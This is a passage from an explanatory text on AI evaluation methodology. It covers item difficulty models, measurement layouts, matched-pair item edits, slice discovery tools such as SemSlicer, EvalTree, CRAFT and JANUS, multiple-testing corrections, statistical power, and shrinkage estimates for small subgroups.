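Suppose the weights are −1.5, 0.4 and 1.0. An unfamiliar item with three reasoning steps has a difficulty of 0.7, and a system of ability 1 has a 57% chance of solving it. The same item on a familiar topic would have a difficulty of −0.3, and the system's chance would be 79%. The analyst estimates three weights instead of a difficulty for every item. Each weight gives the effect of one demand with the others held constant, provided the test contains enough items that are high in one demand and low in another.

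The model is strict, because it treats any two items with the same labels as equally hard. METR's data show how wrong that can be, since GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others. von Davier (2026), in *The Computational Assessment Stack*, describes the linear logistic test model as a special case of explanatory item response models, a wider family in which the properties of items explain their parameters. A member of this family can add a residual to each item's difficulty:

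difficulty = w0 + w1 × reasoning steps + w2 × unfamiliar + residual

The residual covers whatever the labels miss. Nguyen and Fithian's second model of METR's data includes such a residual, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

The residual also prevents the analyst from overestimating how much evidence there is. If 1,000 systems answer 50 items, there are 50,000 results but only 50 items from which to learn what makes an item hard. A model without residuals treats the results as 50,000 separate pieces of evidence, so it gives the weights far too small a margin of error.

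von Davier, who works at the language-learning company Duolingo, proposes computing the predictors from a map of the skills that a test covers. They would include how advanced an item's skills are, how many other skills they build on, and how far apart they lie on the map. This is a design for future tests, and the predictors are illustrations rather than tested findings.

The basic form of these models uses the same weights for every system, so, like the Rasch model, it can't show that one system struggles with long tasks and another with unfamiliar ones. An analyst can let the weights differ between systems, but then needs enough varied items to estimate a full set of weights for each system.

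### Measurement layouts

A measurement layout models each system as having several abilities and specifies how each ability meets the demands of an item. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, developed the method for cases where a single failure has several possible explanations.

The main example is a software agent in a simulated arena, where a reward has gone out of sight behind one of three walls. To get it, the agent has to act as if the reward still exists (object permanence), remember which wall it is behind, and find a way over ramps and around the wall. If the agent fails, it could lack any of the three abilities. But if it does well on other tasks that have difficult routes and on tasks that demand a lot of memory, the most likely explanation is that it lacks object permanence.

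A measurement layout turns this argument into a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities in which arrows show what depends on what. For the reward task, it works roughly as follows:

1. The analyst enters the known features of each item, such as the distance to the reward, the number of hiding places and the time the reward spends out of sight.
2. Each unknown ability starts with a wide range of possible values.
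3. For each ability, a formula converts the gap between ability and demand into a chance of coping with that part of the item. The demand on object permanence, for example, is the number of hiding places multiplied by the time out of sight.
4. Another formula combines these chances into the probability of overall success.
5. A program searches for the ability values that make the agent's actual successes and failures probable, and reports a range for each.

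The analyst can then run the network forwards to predict results on new items. Unlike item response theory, the method needs results from only one agent, so the estimates of that agent's abilities don't change when other agents join the test. But the analyst has to write the formulas, which takes detailed knowledge of the tasks.

Burden and colleagues first tried a small layout on 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics and 69 simple tasks. It included navigation, vision, a preference for left or right, and a term for unexplained noise. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, its forecasts on held-out tasks were more accurate than forecasts based on each agent's average. The ability estimates were quite uncertain. Juohmaru, one of the more predictable agents, had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5 on a scale up to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

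Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so the researchers ran a second test with 30 synthetic agents. One team invented the agents and simulated their results on object-permanence tasks. The other team knew the tasks but not the agents, and tried to infer each agent's abilities from its results.

The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence but also one specific weakness, such as poor memory. It missed the "fraudsters", which lacked object permanence but used tricks that the layout had no term for, such as going to where the reward was last visible.

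The root-mean-square error for object permanence across all 30 agents was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.29 that guessing 0.5 for every agent would give if true abilities were spread evenly over the scale. The error was 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features included in the layout. Evaluators of real systems can't know in advance whether a system's behaviour depends only on the features they have included.

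One of the mistakes came from confounding. The first team had given an agent object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout did not record the type of task, and the cup tasks were also the only object-permanence tasks without raised platforms. The second team wrongly concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, an explanation that also fitted the results.

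### Can a strong ability make up for a weak one?

The formula for combining abilities is an assumption that can greatly affect the results. In a compensatory model, the analyst adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The linear logistic test model similarly adds up demands, and von Davier describes a model that adds up a test-taker's weighted abilities. Burden and colleagues instead multiply the chances of success, so an agent with a 95% chance of handling the route, a 95% chance of remembering the wall and a 10% chance of searching for a hidden object succeeds only 9% of the time.

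The table compares two systems on an item that demands both knowledge and reasoning. The first two columns show each system's ability minus the item's demand.

| System | Knowledge | Reasoning | Success if abilities add | Success if chances multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | +4 | −2 | 88% | 12% |
| Balanced | +1 | +1 | 88% | 53% |

The right model depends on the task. A system might answer a chemistry question either by recalling the fact or by working it out, so a good memory can replace some reasoning. In the arena, excellent navigation is useless to an agent that can't see the reward. Many tasks fall in between, and Burden and colleagues note that a generalised mean can represent them.

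The data can distinguish between the two models only if the test includes items that are demanding in only the first respect, only the second, and both. In many existing benchmarks, the two demands rise together, so the models fit about equally well. Their predictions would still differ sharply for a system that is strong in one ability and weak in the other, on an item that needs the weak one. That is usually the prediction an evaluator cares about.

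Small risks of failure also accumulate across demands, as in the exercise with ten additions. A system with an independent 88% chance of meeting each of four demands meets all four only 60% of the time, even if it has no particular weakness.

### Changing one attribute on purpose

All the methods so far try to separate overlapping attributes after the test is written. An evaluator can avoid much of the overlap by making two versions of an item that differ in only one attribute and giving both to the same system.

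Kwa and colleagues did this with one task, in which an agent searches folders for a fact from a particular report. In the messier version, they gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes on the messier version instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%.

The explanation seems to be that the original question mentioned the "AR report", while the file called it the "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the question left out the name, the model searched more widely. The researchers had therefore both removed the name and scrambled the files, and removing the name probably mattered more. They ran the agents about a hundred times. If that total covers both versions, the 16-point difference could also be due to chance. Even so, the case is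 a useful warning that a change that makes a task harder for people may not make it harder for AI.

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text on a larger scale. It defines 17 kinds of small edit, from a misspelt word to a change of dialect. GPT-4o wrote the edited items, and the researchers discarded those in which too many characters had changed. For the classification tasks, human annotators then checked that the edit was present and the text fluent, and chose the correct answer again without seeing the original answer. Choosing again is essential because an edit can change the answer, as when "They were afraid of the robots" becomes "They were not afraid of the robots". For the mathematics and instruction tasks, the researchers rechecked the answers themselves.

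Each kind of edit produced about 100 pairs per task. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model got exactly one version right. The table gives averages over eight models for the first two tasks and five for the others.

| Task | All edits | Negation | Most disruptive edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 8.4% | 7.4% | Names and terms from other regions, 25.8% |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 11.1% | 24.4% | Active to passive voice, 26.2% |
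| School mathematics | 2.9% | 12.8% | Negation |
| Following instructions | 10.5% | 23.2% | Negation |

(For finding names, where an answer can be partly right, the figures are average changes in score.)

Spelling mistakes had little effect in most tasks, and they affected larger models less. On school mathematics, spelling edits changed 10% of results for the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 2% for the largest, while negation changed 22% and 18%. Results for GPT-5, the newest model in the study, still changed on 7% of the negated mathematics problems and 23% of the negated instructions.

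Otmakhova and colleagues count improvements as failures of robustness because they think a model shouldn't depend on the wording, whether it helps or hurts. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the score doesn't measure how an edit affects success. Names from other regions had the highest score in name-finding, and in most of those cases the edit made the task easier. A model that sometimes changes its answer when asked the same question again will also score above zero, even if the edit had no effect.

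The results for negation need the most care because adding "not" to a mathematics problem often creates a new problem with a different answer, and the new problem may be harder. That could explain the mathematics failures, which Otmakhova and colleagues attribute to memorised solutions because the models ignored the changed premise. Their explanation is also plausible, since the original problems had been public for years.

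### Generating items from settings

A generator can control structure as well as wording. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) built one for defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, a contract may seem valid until we learn that one party signed under threat. The generator writes premises, rules and priorities, nearly always in symbols, and a program computes which claims still hold. A separately written program got the same results, so faulty answer keys are much less of a worry than in most benchmarks.

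The fixed version, from September 2026, has 1,440 items covering 12 tasks at 15 levels. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the 18 models, solved 88.1% of the items at levels 1 to 5 and 76.5% at levels 11 to 15. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 45.2% to 16.0%.

However, a higher level can mean longer chains of reasoning, more branches, more competing arguments and more distractions at once. Deveci and colleagues therefore compared two regressions for each task, pooling 20 combinations of model and settings. With level as the only predictor, higher levels clearly lowered success in 11 of the 12 tasks. When they added the items' structural properties, the effect of level was no longer detectable in 11 of the 12.

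This fits the view that levels matter only through the structure they add. But level may still have a separate effect that wasn't detected, because level and structure overlap so much that the margins of error became several times wider. In the task of overturning a given claim, the estimated effect of level shrank by only about a third and stopped being significant mainly because of the wider margin.

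In one task, models had to give the status of several claims. Longer chains of reasoning were associated with more errors in 19 of the 20 combinations, but the number of claims in the question was not associated with more errors in any of them.

The benchmark also shows how a matched comparison can differ from an unmatched one. Its items use two rules for deciding which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. The "last-link" rule compares only their final steps, and the "weakest-link" rule compares their weakest parts. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of last-link items and 71.8% of weakest-link items. But the generator made the two groups separately, so they may differ in other ways, and Deveci and colleagues call this comparison descriptive.

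Switching 60 weakest-link items from one task to the last-link rule, with the questions unchanged, raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 16.7% to 26.7%, with a 95% interval for the gain from 1.7 to 20 points. Switching 60 last-link items to the weakest-link rule lowered its success rate by 3.3 points, with an interval from a 15-point loss to a 10-point gain. So the rule probably matters for this model on this task, but the evidence is much weaker than the 21-point gap for Gemini suggests.

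In another matched pair, a model has to add rules that overturn a conclusion. One version also allows strict rules, which have no exceptions. With strict rules allowed, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 86.7% to 60.0%, while Qwen3.5-9B rose from 20.8% to 44.2%. Strict rules make shorter solutions possible, and the scorer rejects any answer more than twice as long as the shortest known one. The version with strict rules therefore offers more options but also sets a tighter length limit, and the comparison measures the effect of both changes together.

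### Which designs support causal claims?

The claim that length lowers success means that the system would fail more often if the items were longer but otherwise the same. Matched pairs test this directly, as long as the edit changes only the intended attribute and the answer key is right for both versions. A generator can support the same claim without pairs if it sets each attribute independently and at random, because long and short items will then be alike on average in every other respect. ArgGYM's levels don't meet this condition, because one setting changes several properties at once.

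Labels on existing items usually separate attributes much less well than a randomised experiment would, because nobody assigned the attributes at random. A writer who wants a hard question may choose an obscure topic, add steps and write more text in the same item. Items with a rare attribute may also come mostly from one benchmark, with its own format and rate of wrong answer keys. Stratification, regression and measurement layouts can adjust only for differences that someone has labelled.

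The way designers select items can even create an overlap that wasn't there. Take 400 items, 100 for each combination of long or short and familiar or unfamiliar, and suppose the designers keep only those that an older model fails:

| Items | Share the older model fails | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Short, familiar | 10% | 10 |
| Long, familiar | 30% | 30 |
| Short, unfamiliar | 50% | 50 |
| Long, unfamiliar | 70% | 70 |

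Length and familiarity were unrelated before the selection, which kept only items that the older model got wrong. Afterwards, 83% of the short items are unfamiliar, against 70% of the long ones, because the short items that the older model got wrong were more likely to be hard for a reason other than length. If a new system gets 90% of familiar items and 50% of unfamiliar items right, whatever their length, it will now score about 57% on short items and 62% on long ones, and so will seem better at long tasks. Many benchmark designers filter their questions against current models in this way.

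Labelled results are still a good guide to which attributes to test experimentally. The evaluator then has to decide what changing an attribute means, which is often difficult. For example, an evaluator can lengthen an item by adding irrelevant text, adding steps that must all be right, or stating the same facts in more words. A system may perform well after the first change but fail after the second, so an experiment on length has a clear interpretation only if the evaluator specifies how the items were lengthened.

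## How are unknown weak spots found and checked against chance?

Every method so far starts from an attribute that somebody thought to label. A system may also fail on items that share a property nobody has considered, and slice discovery searches the results for such groups. The search nearly always returns some groups, but some will be wrongly described and some will be due to chance, so evaluators need to check each one before they report it.

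### Slice discovery

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Represent each item as a list of numbers (an embedding), so that similar items get similar numbers. A neural network does this.
2. Group items with similar embeddings, often taking into account whether the system failed on them.
3. Rank the groups by error rate.
4. Describe in words what the members of each high-ranking group have in common.

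Researchers developed this procedure for image classifiers, and *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives a short history. GEORGE (2020) clustered the images in each class by the classifier's internal representations. Spotlight (2022) searched those representations for dense regions where the classifier did badly. With both methods, people still had to work out what the images in a group had in common.

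Domino (2022) added descriptions of the groups using CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one shared space. According to *CASPER* (2026), Domino compared each group with a stock of candidate phrases and picked the closest match. *FailureAtlas* (2025) reports that the groups from such early methods often lacked a clear common theme. Newer methods tag each image with attributes first and then form groups from the tags.

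CB-SLICE itself works on concept bottleneck models. These are classifiers that first estimate whether an image shows certain concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then choose a class, such as melanoma, from those estimates alone. The method uses only images that the classifier got wrong:

1. To find the concepts behind the errors, a program sets one concept at a time to "absent" and to "present" and measures how far the class probabilities move. It weights the two changes by the probability that the classifier gave to each value, and keeps the concepts with the largest average effect for each class.
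2. It clusters the misclassified images by their estimates for these concepts. Extra terms in the clustering favour groups whose members share both the true concepts and the mistaken estimates.
3. To explain a group, it changes each concept again and measures how far an image's probability of belonging to the group moves. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords.
4. It ranks a group higher if its members received the same wrong class and lie close together, and lower if the group is very small.

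The keywords come from the classifier's own calculation, whereas Domino's phrases come from a separate model that may have nothing to do with the error. Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovers known biases better than earlier methods. But its first step gives little weight to a concept that the classifier is confidently wrong about, because the classifier then gives the correct value a probability near zero. The method also doesn't work on an ordinary language model, which has no layer of named concepts. And since it clusters only failures, its ranking doesn't show how often the classifier succeeds on similar images.

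### When a discovered group misleads

Suppose a classifier misses 15% of stop signs, whatever the weather. In 200 photographs of stop signs in snow, it misses 30. An algorithm that groups similar-looking failures could return 20 of those 30, and anyone who saw them would conclude that the classifier has trouble with snow. All 20 photographs do show snow, but the classifier is no worse in snow than in other weather. The group hides this because it leaves out the 170 snowy photographs that the classifier got right.

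Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people draw false conclusions from discovered groups. They trained a classifier to detect objects in everyday photographs, then showed groups of 20 images to 15 computer science students. The groups came from Domino, from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, or from a random draw of failures. Each student saw 12 groups and wrote down what kind of image seemed to cause each group's failures.

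The researchers then searched the collection for images matching each of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its average for that kind of object. They found enough images to check 136 descriptions, of which 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random failures, and only Domino's lead over random failures was statistically significant. The result for any single description is rough, because an accuracy estimate from 15 to 40 images can easily be 15 points off.

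Descriptions that fit their group well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups. The students also interpreted the same images differently. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

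In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) involve a person earlier. An annotator judges whether errors selected by their algorithm belong to the same slice, and the algorithm selects mainly errors whose grouping is uncertain. For several slices in toxicity classification, it reached competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the slice labels. This reduces the labelling needed to group errors, but the groups still consist only of errors, so they need the same check as Domino's.

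### Testing a stated description

An evaluator can avoid the problem by starting from the description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that turns a phrase such as "Muslim" into the question "Is the text related to Muslim?" A language model answers the question for every item in the test, whether the system passed or failed it. The items answered "yes" form the slice, and the evaluator compares the system's accuracy on them with its accuracy overall.

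Keyword search is simpler but misses too much. In a set of hotel reviews, the word "location" appeared in only 6% of the reviews that dealt with location. Yang and colleagues wrote a longer search pattern after reading 30% of those reviews, and it found 65% of them.

SemSlicer was tested on four datasets with 26 slices whose true membership was known, such as comments that mention women. In the most accurate automatic version, GPT-4 Turbo labels eight examples and a smaller model uses them to label everything else. This version had an average F1 score of 71.6%. F1 combines the share of selected items that belong in the slice with the share of the slice that the tool found. Human editing raised the score to 75.9%. Labelling 6,000 comments for one slice cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

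The systems did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 true slices. SemSlicer flagged all seven and wrongly flagged one other. It was often right even when its labels were poor. Its F1 score for labelling comments about women was only 42.5%, but it estimated the classifier's accuracy on them at 89.4%, close to the true 87.3% and well below the overall 93.5%.

The false alarm concerned comments about gay people in a test of hate-speech detection. The classifier was right on 70.6% of these comments, slightly above its average, but on only 63.8% of the comments SemSlicer selected for its "gay" slice. It was right on only 53.3% of the test's comments about trans people. If SemSlicer had put all of those in the "gay" slice too, its F1 score would be about 70% and the slice's accuracy about 63%, almost exactly the published figures. So SemSlicer probably found a real weakness on comments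 about trans people but labelled it as a weakness on comments about gay people.

A description can also be wrong for the evaluator's purpose. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher then realised that the interesting property was an imbalance of power, and a second run with that description worked much better. SemSlicer cannot suggest such descriptions itself. *GH-ESD* (2025) combines the two approaches for object detectors, using a language model to propose possible failure patterns and then testing them statistically.

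### Capability trees

For language models, similar wording is a poor guide to what makes items alike, because two questions about trains may require quite different abilities. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups items by the ability they require. It has four stages:

1. A language model writes a short description of the capability that each item tests, without mentioning the item's content.
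2. Another model converts each description into an embedding.
3. A program splits the items into clusters of similar descriptions, splits each cluster again, and continues until every branch ends in a single item. At each split, it chooses the number of clusters that gives the clearest separation.
4. Working upwards from single items, a language model summarises the descriptions below each branching point, or node.

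The resulting tree has broad capabilities near the top and narrow ones near the bottom. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometry with trigonometry.

EvalTree identifies weaknesses by testing whether accuracy at a node is significantly below a threshold the user sets. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the system solves 12 of a node's 30 items. A system with a true rate of 60% would do that badly only about 2% of the time, so the node counts as weak. EvalTree reports a node only if all its sufficiently large children are weak too. If a system fails at abstract algebra but is good at basic arithmetic, reporting "algebra" would be too broad, so EvalTree continues down the tree.

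Zeng and colleagues checked the descriptions on items not used to build the tree. A language model picked out the new items that fitted each description, including those the system got right, which avoids the problem with the snowy stop signs. The system was less accurate on items that fitted EvalTree's weaknesses than on items that fitted those found by two earlier methods, TextDiff and QualEval. However, the comparison uses the threshold for each method that gave the lowest accuracy on the test items themselves, which makes all three methods look better than they would in practice.

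Zeng and colleagues also generated training data aimed at the weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B. Training on this data raised the model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on data aimed at mathematical reasoning in general.

Sometimes a model's apparent weakness comes from the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models at a node about ethical and inclusive communication. Many of the prompts there were toxic requests, and GPT-4 ranked low because it refused them while voters tended to prefer models that complied.

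### Skill slices from worked solutions

A tree puts each item in one place at every level, but an item may require several skills. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each item and name the skill used in each step in increasingly specific terms. Reading a piece of music might yield "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". All items that share a skill form a slice, even if they come from different benchmarks.

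They labelled 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks and obtained 278 slices with at least 100 items each. In a sample of the skills, other models judged 94.1% relevant, and people judged 95.7% relevant in a smaller sample. The rate was about the same for items that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so a mistaken solution can still list relevant skills. The checks did not cover skills that GPT-4o left out.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, had overall accuracies within 0.4 points of one another. Compared with the average of the other two, Gemini was 18 points better at computing molar mass and 19 points worse at applying constitutional law. These were the most extreme gaps among hundreds of slices, and chance alone could produce gaps of 10 points or more in a slice of 100 items. But Gemini's weaknesses were nearly all in law and its strengths in mathematics and science, a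 pattern that chance would not explain.

Better evidence comes from routing. Moayeri and colleagues sent each item to the model that scored best on the skills the item required, calculating those scores from the other items. Accuracy was about 3 points higher than when a single model answered every item. Some of this gain may come from knowing which model does best on each benchmark, because the scores included other items from the same benchmark.

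### Clustering grading criteria

When a task has a long answer, a low score doesn't show which part went wrong. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tests in which experts have written criteria for each answer, such as citing the controlling statute or picking the correct line of a cash-flow statement. A language model describes the capability behind each criterion, and CRAFT arranges these descriptions in a tree. Another model marks each criterion as passed or failed, so a single answer can count as a success at one node and a failure at another.

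Gupta and colleagues built a six-level tree from 20,443 criteria for 1,161 prompts in finance and law. They used it to find nodes where four small open models were weak, then trained each model on examples aimed at those nodes. They trained comparison copies on examples aimed at weaknesses that EvalTree found, or on untargeted examples from the same field. They then tested the trained models on 13 other benchmarks.

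| Model | Finance: untargeted | Finance: EvalTree | Finance: CRAFT | Law: untargeted | Law: EvalTree | Law: CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT has the highest average in seven of the eight comparisons, but only three of its leads exceed two points. The margins of error account for variation between repeated answers from the trained models but not between training runs, so the small leads may be due to chance. EvalTree beat untargeted data in just five of the eight comparisons. Higher scores after training are also indirect evidence that the diagnosis was right, because good training examples could help even if they targeted the wrong weakness.

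CRAFT considers only nodes with more than 30 criteria. This minimum may not protect much against noise, because each prompt has about 18 criteria on average, so 30 of them could come from a handful of answers. CRAFT also starts with a strict pass-rate threshold and relaxes it until it has the planned number of weak nodes, so it would list weaknesses even for a model whose failures followed no pattern.

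### How many weak spots would luck produce?

Suppose an evaluator tests 40 attributes, none of which affects the system's performance. The tests are independent, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%, and the average number is two. EvalTree runs a separate test at every node it visits and does not correct for the number of tests, and the tree for a large benchmark can have hundreds of nodes.

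A permutation test measures how large a gap luck can produce. Suppose an evaluation has six long items and 14 short ones, and a system fails five of the long items and three of the short ones. The failure rates differ by 62 percentage points. A program then assigns the label "long" to six items at random, many times over, and recalculates the gap each time. A gap of at least 62 points in either direction appears in 1.8% of these shuffles, so the p-value is 0.018. The test assumes that, if length made no difference, the eight failures could equally well have fallen on any of the items, which is doubtful when an evaluation contains groups of near-identical items.

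When there are many attributes, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the proportion of false alarms among the findings. The evaluator chooses an acceptable proportion, say 10%, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten attributes, the limit is 1% for the smallest, 2% for the next, and so on:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 3% |
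| 4 | 3.8% | 4% |
| 5 | 21% | 5% |

The last p-value within its limit is at rank 4, so the evaluator keeps the first four attributes, including the one at rank 3, whose p-value is above its limit. If the evaluator repeated the audit many times, on average at most 10% of the findings would be false. This guarantee requires valid p-values and holds only for some kinds of dependence between the tests.

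Held-out confirmation is simpler. The evaluator looks for patterns in one part of the items, then uses the rest to check the few that stand out. A real pattern will usually reappear, though with a smaller gap because the evaluator picked it partly because its gap was large, while one that arose by luck would reappear only by chance. Splitting the items leaves fewer for each step.

### JANUS

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) combine shuffling with held-out confirmation in a procedure called JANUS. The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, without looking at the errors that the audit will use, and divides the items into discovery and held-out sets. JANUS then makes decoys by shuffling the labels of randomly chosen properties across the discovery items. Each decoy has as many "yes" labels as the original property but no connection with the errors.

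Next, JANUS looks for the lowest threshold on the gap in error rates that would let few false patterns through. The controlled audit had ten real properties and 200 decoys, so for every 20 decoys that pass a threshold, one false alarm is expected among the real properties. If six real properties pass, at most 12 decoys can pass, which corresponds to 0.6 expected false alarms, or 10% of six. A property that passes must then show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on the held-out items.

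For the controlled audit, Repantis and colleagues wrote 160 questions about tables of staff, projects and renewal codes, and gave them to Claude Haiku 4.5. In half the questions, one lookup led from a project to its code. In the other half, the model had to go from the project to a vendor, from the vendor to a subsidiary, and from there to the code. It answered 102 questions correctly. The error rate was 65% with the long chain and 7.5% with the short one, and in several cases the model returned the vendor's key instead of continuing. JANUS confirmed six patterns:

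| Property | Error with it | Error without it | Gap, discovery | Gap, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusing names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
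| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six involve the long chain, and Repantis and colleagues treat them as one finding. Questions with a long chain and running text had a lower error rate than long-chain questions as a whole, so there is no sign that running text made them harder, and the combination passed because of the chain. JANUS can rule out chance as an explanation, but it does not address confounding between attributes.

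JANUS confirmed no weak spots on two public benchmarks. It checked seven properties on MuSiQue, which requires facts from several paragraphs, and 41 on the shorter items of LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. The same model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue and 56 of 115 on the LongBench v2 items. SliceLine, a program that searches for combinations of properties with high error rates, found groups on LongBench v2 with error rates of 85% to 93%. An auditor who didn't check these groups against chance might well have reported them as weak spots.

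In an earlier version of the LongBench audit, 20 of 34 properties had gaps of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one exceeded the level that 95% of decoys stayed below. That property's gap fell from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 points on the held-out items.

Standard methods did just as well. With the same data and held-out check, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% confirmed the same six patterns in the controlled audit, and at 5% it confirmed two. A stricter permutation rule, which compares each gap with the largest gap for any property in each shuffle, confirmed three. None of the standard methods confirmed any patterns on the public benchmarks.

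Repantis and colleagues also measured false alarms by shuffling the errors 50,000 times, so that any confirmed pattern had to be false. JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 3.3% of shuffles for the controlled audit, 2.6% for MuSiQue and 8.5% for LongBench v2. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% confirmed at least one in 1.4% to 1.6% of shuffles. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's rate on LongBench v2 to 3.7%. An evaluator with yes-or-no labels therefore has little reason to prefer decoys to an ordinary permutation test with a correction, and Repantis and colleagues do not claim that JANUS is better.

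### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. Repantis and colleagues estimated it by simulating audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate from 40% by a known amount. JANUS confirmed a 10-point difference in less than 4% of the simulations and a 15-point difference in less than 10%. For 80% power, the true difference had to be about 36 or 37 points in the controlled and MuSiQue designs and 46 or 47 in the LongBench design.

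Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a system has one 15-point weakness and that it has none. A MuSiQue-sized audit produces no findings about 90% of the time if the weakness exists and about 97% of the time if it doesn't. An audit without findings therefore lowers the probability of the weakness only slightly, from 50% to about 48%.

Larger tests help, but the number of items needed grows quickly. To detect a difference between error rates of 40% and 50% with 80% power, a single test at the 5% level needs about 385 items in each group. If the evaluator tests 40 attributes and divides the 5% among them, each test needs about 810 per group. JANUS also requires a difference of at least 10 points on the held-out items, and a true difference of exactly 10 points would pass this check only about half the time, however large the test.

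Weak spots are even harder to confirm when the attribute is rare. By the planning formula in *Measurement Under Selection*, a 15-point difference has an 80% chance of passing the held-out check with about 280 held-out items if half of them have the attribute. If only a tenth have it, the same chance requires almost 780. These counts exclude the items needed for discovery. When an audit finds no weak spots, its report should therefore state how large a weakness the audit could have found.

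### Better estimates for small slices

Combining attributes soon produces tiny slices. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a set of 5,000 diabetes patients in which 2,689 are women, 620 of those women are over 80, and only six of the 620 are Hispanic. An accuracy based on six patients means very little. Evaluators often leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category that can hide a real problem.

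Clinical trials have the same difficulty. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists imprecise estimates, low power, multiple testing and a tendency to read too much into extreme results among the problems of subgroup analysis. It examines a remedy called shrinkage, which pulls each group's estimate towards those of the other groups.

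Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply a standard version, the Fay–Herriot model, to AI systems:

estimate = w × the slice's own rate + (1 − w) × the rate predicted from all slices

w = variance between slices / (variance between slices + sampling variance of this slice)

Suppose slices have an average success rate of 70% and typically differ from it by 10 points, a variance of 0.01. A system passes three of the ten items in one slice. The sampling variance is 0.3 × 0.7/10 = 0.021, so w is about 0.32 and the estimate is 57%. If the system had passed 150 of 500 items, w would be 0.96 and the estimate about 32%, much closer to the observed 30% because the larger slice has less sampling variance.

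The rate predicted from all slices can take account of a slice's attributes. Kawano and colleagues also propose a version for slices that belong to larger categories, so that an estimate for one type of algebra problem can draw on other mathematics problems before history problems. In another refinement, they first make each slice's own rate more precise by using an easily obtained prediction for every item, such as a language model's grade, and correcting for errors with a sample of reliable grades. They tested their methods on a benchmark and on real conversations with AI systems, where they knew every outcome. The estimates were more accurate than those that used each slice alone.

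Shrinkage improves the estimates on average, but not necessarily in every slice. If the system's true success rate on the ten-item slice is 30%, shrinkage has replaced a correct estimate with one that is 27 points too high, which is a serious drawback for somebody looking for weak spots. Shrinkage is good at preventing false alarms from small slices, but an evaluator should still treat a low raw rate in an important slice as a reason to collect more items.

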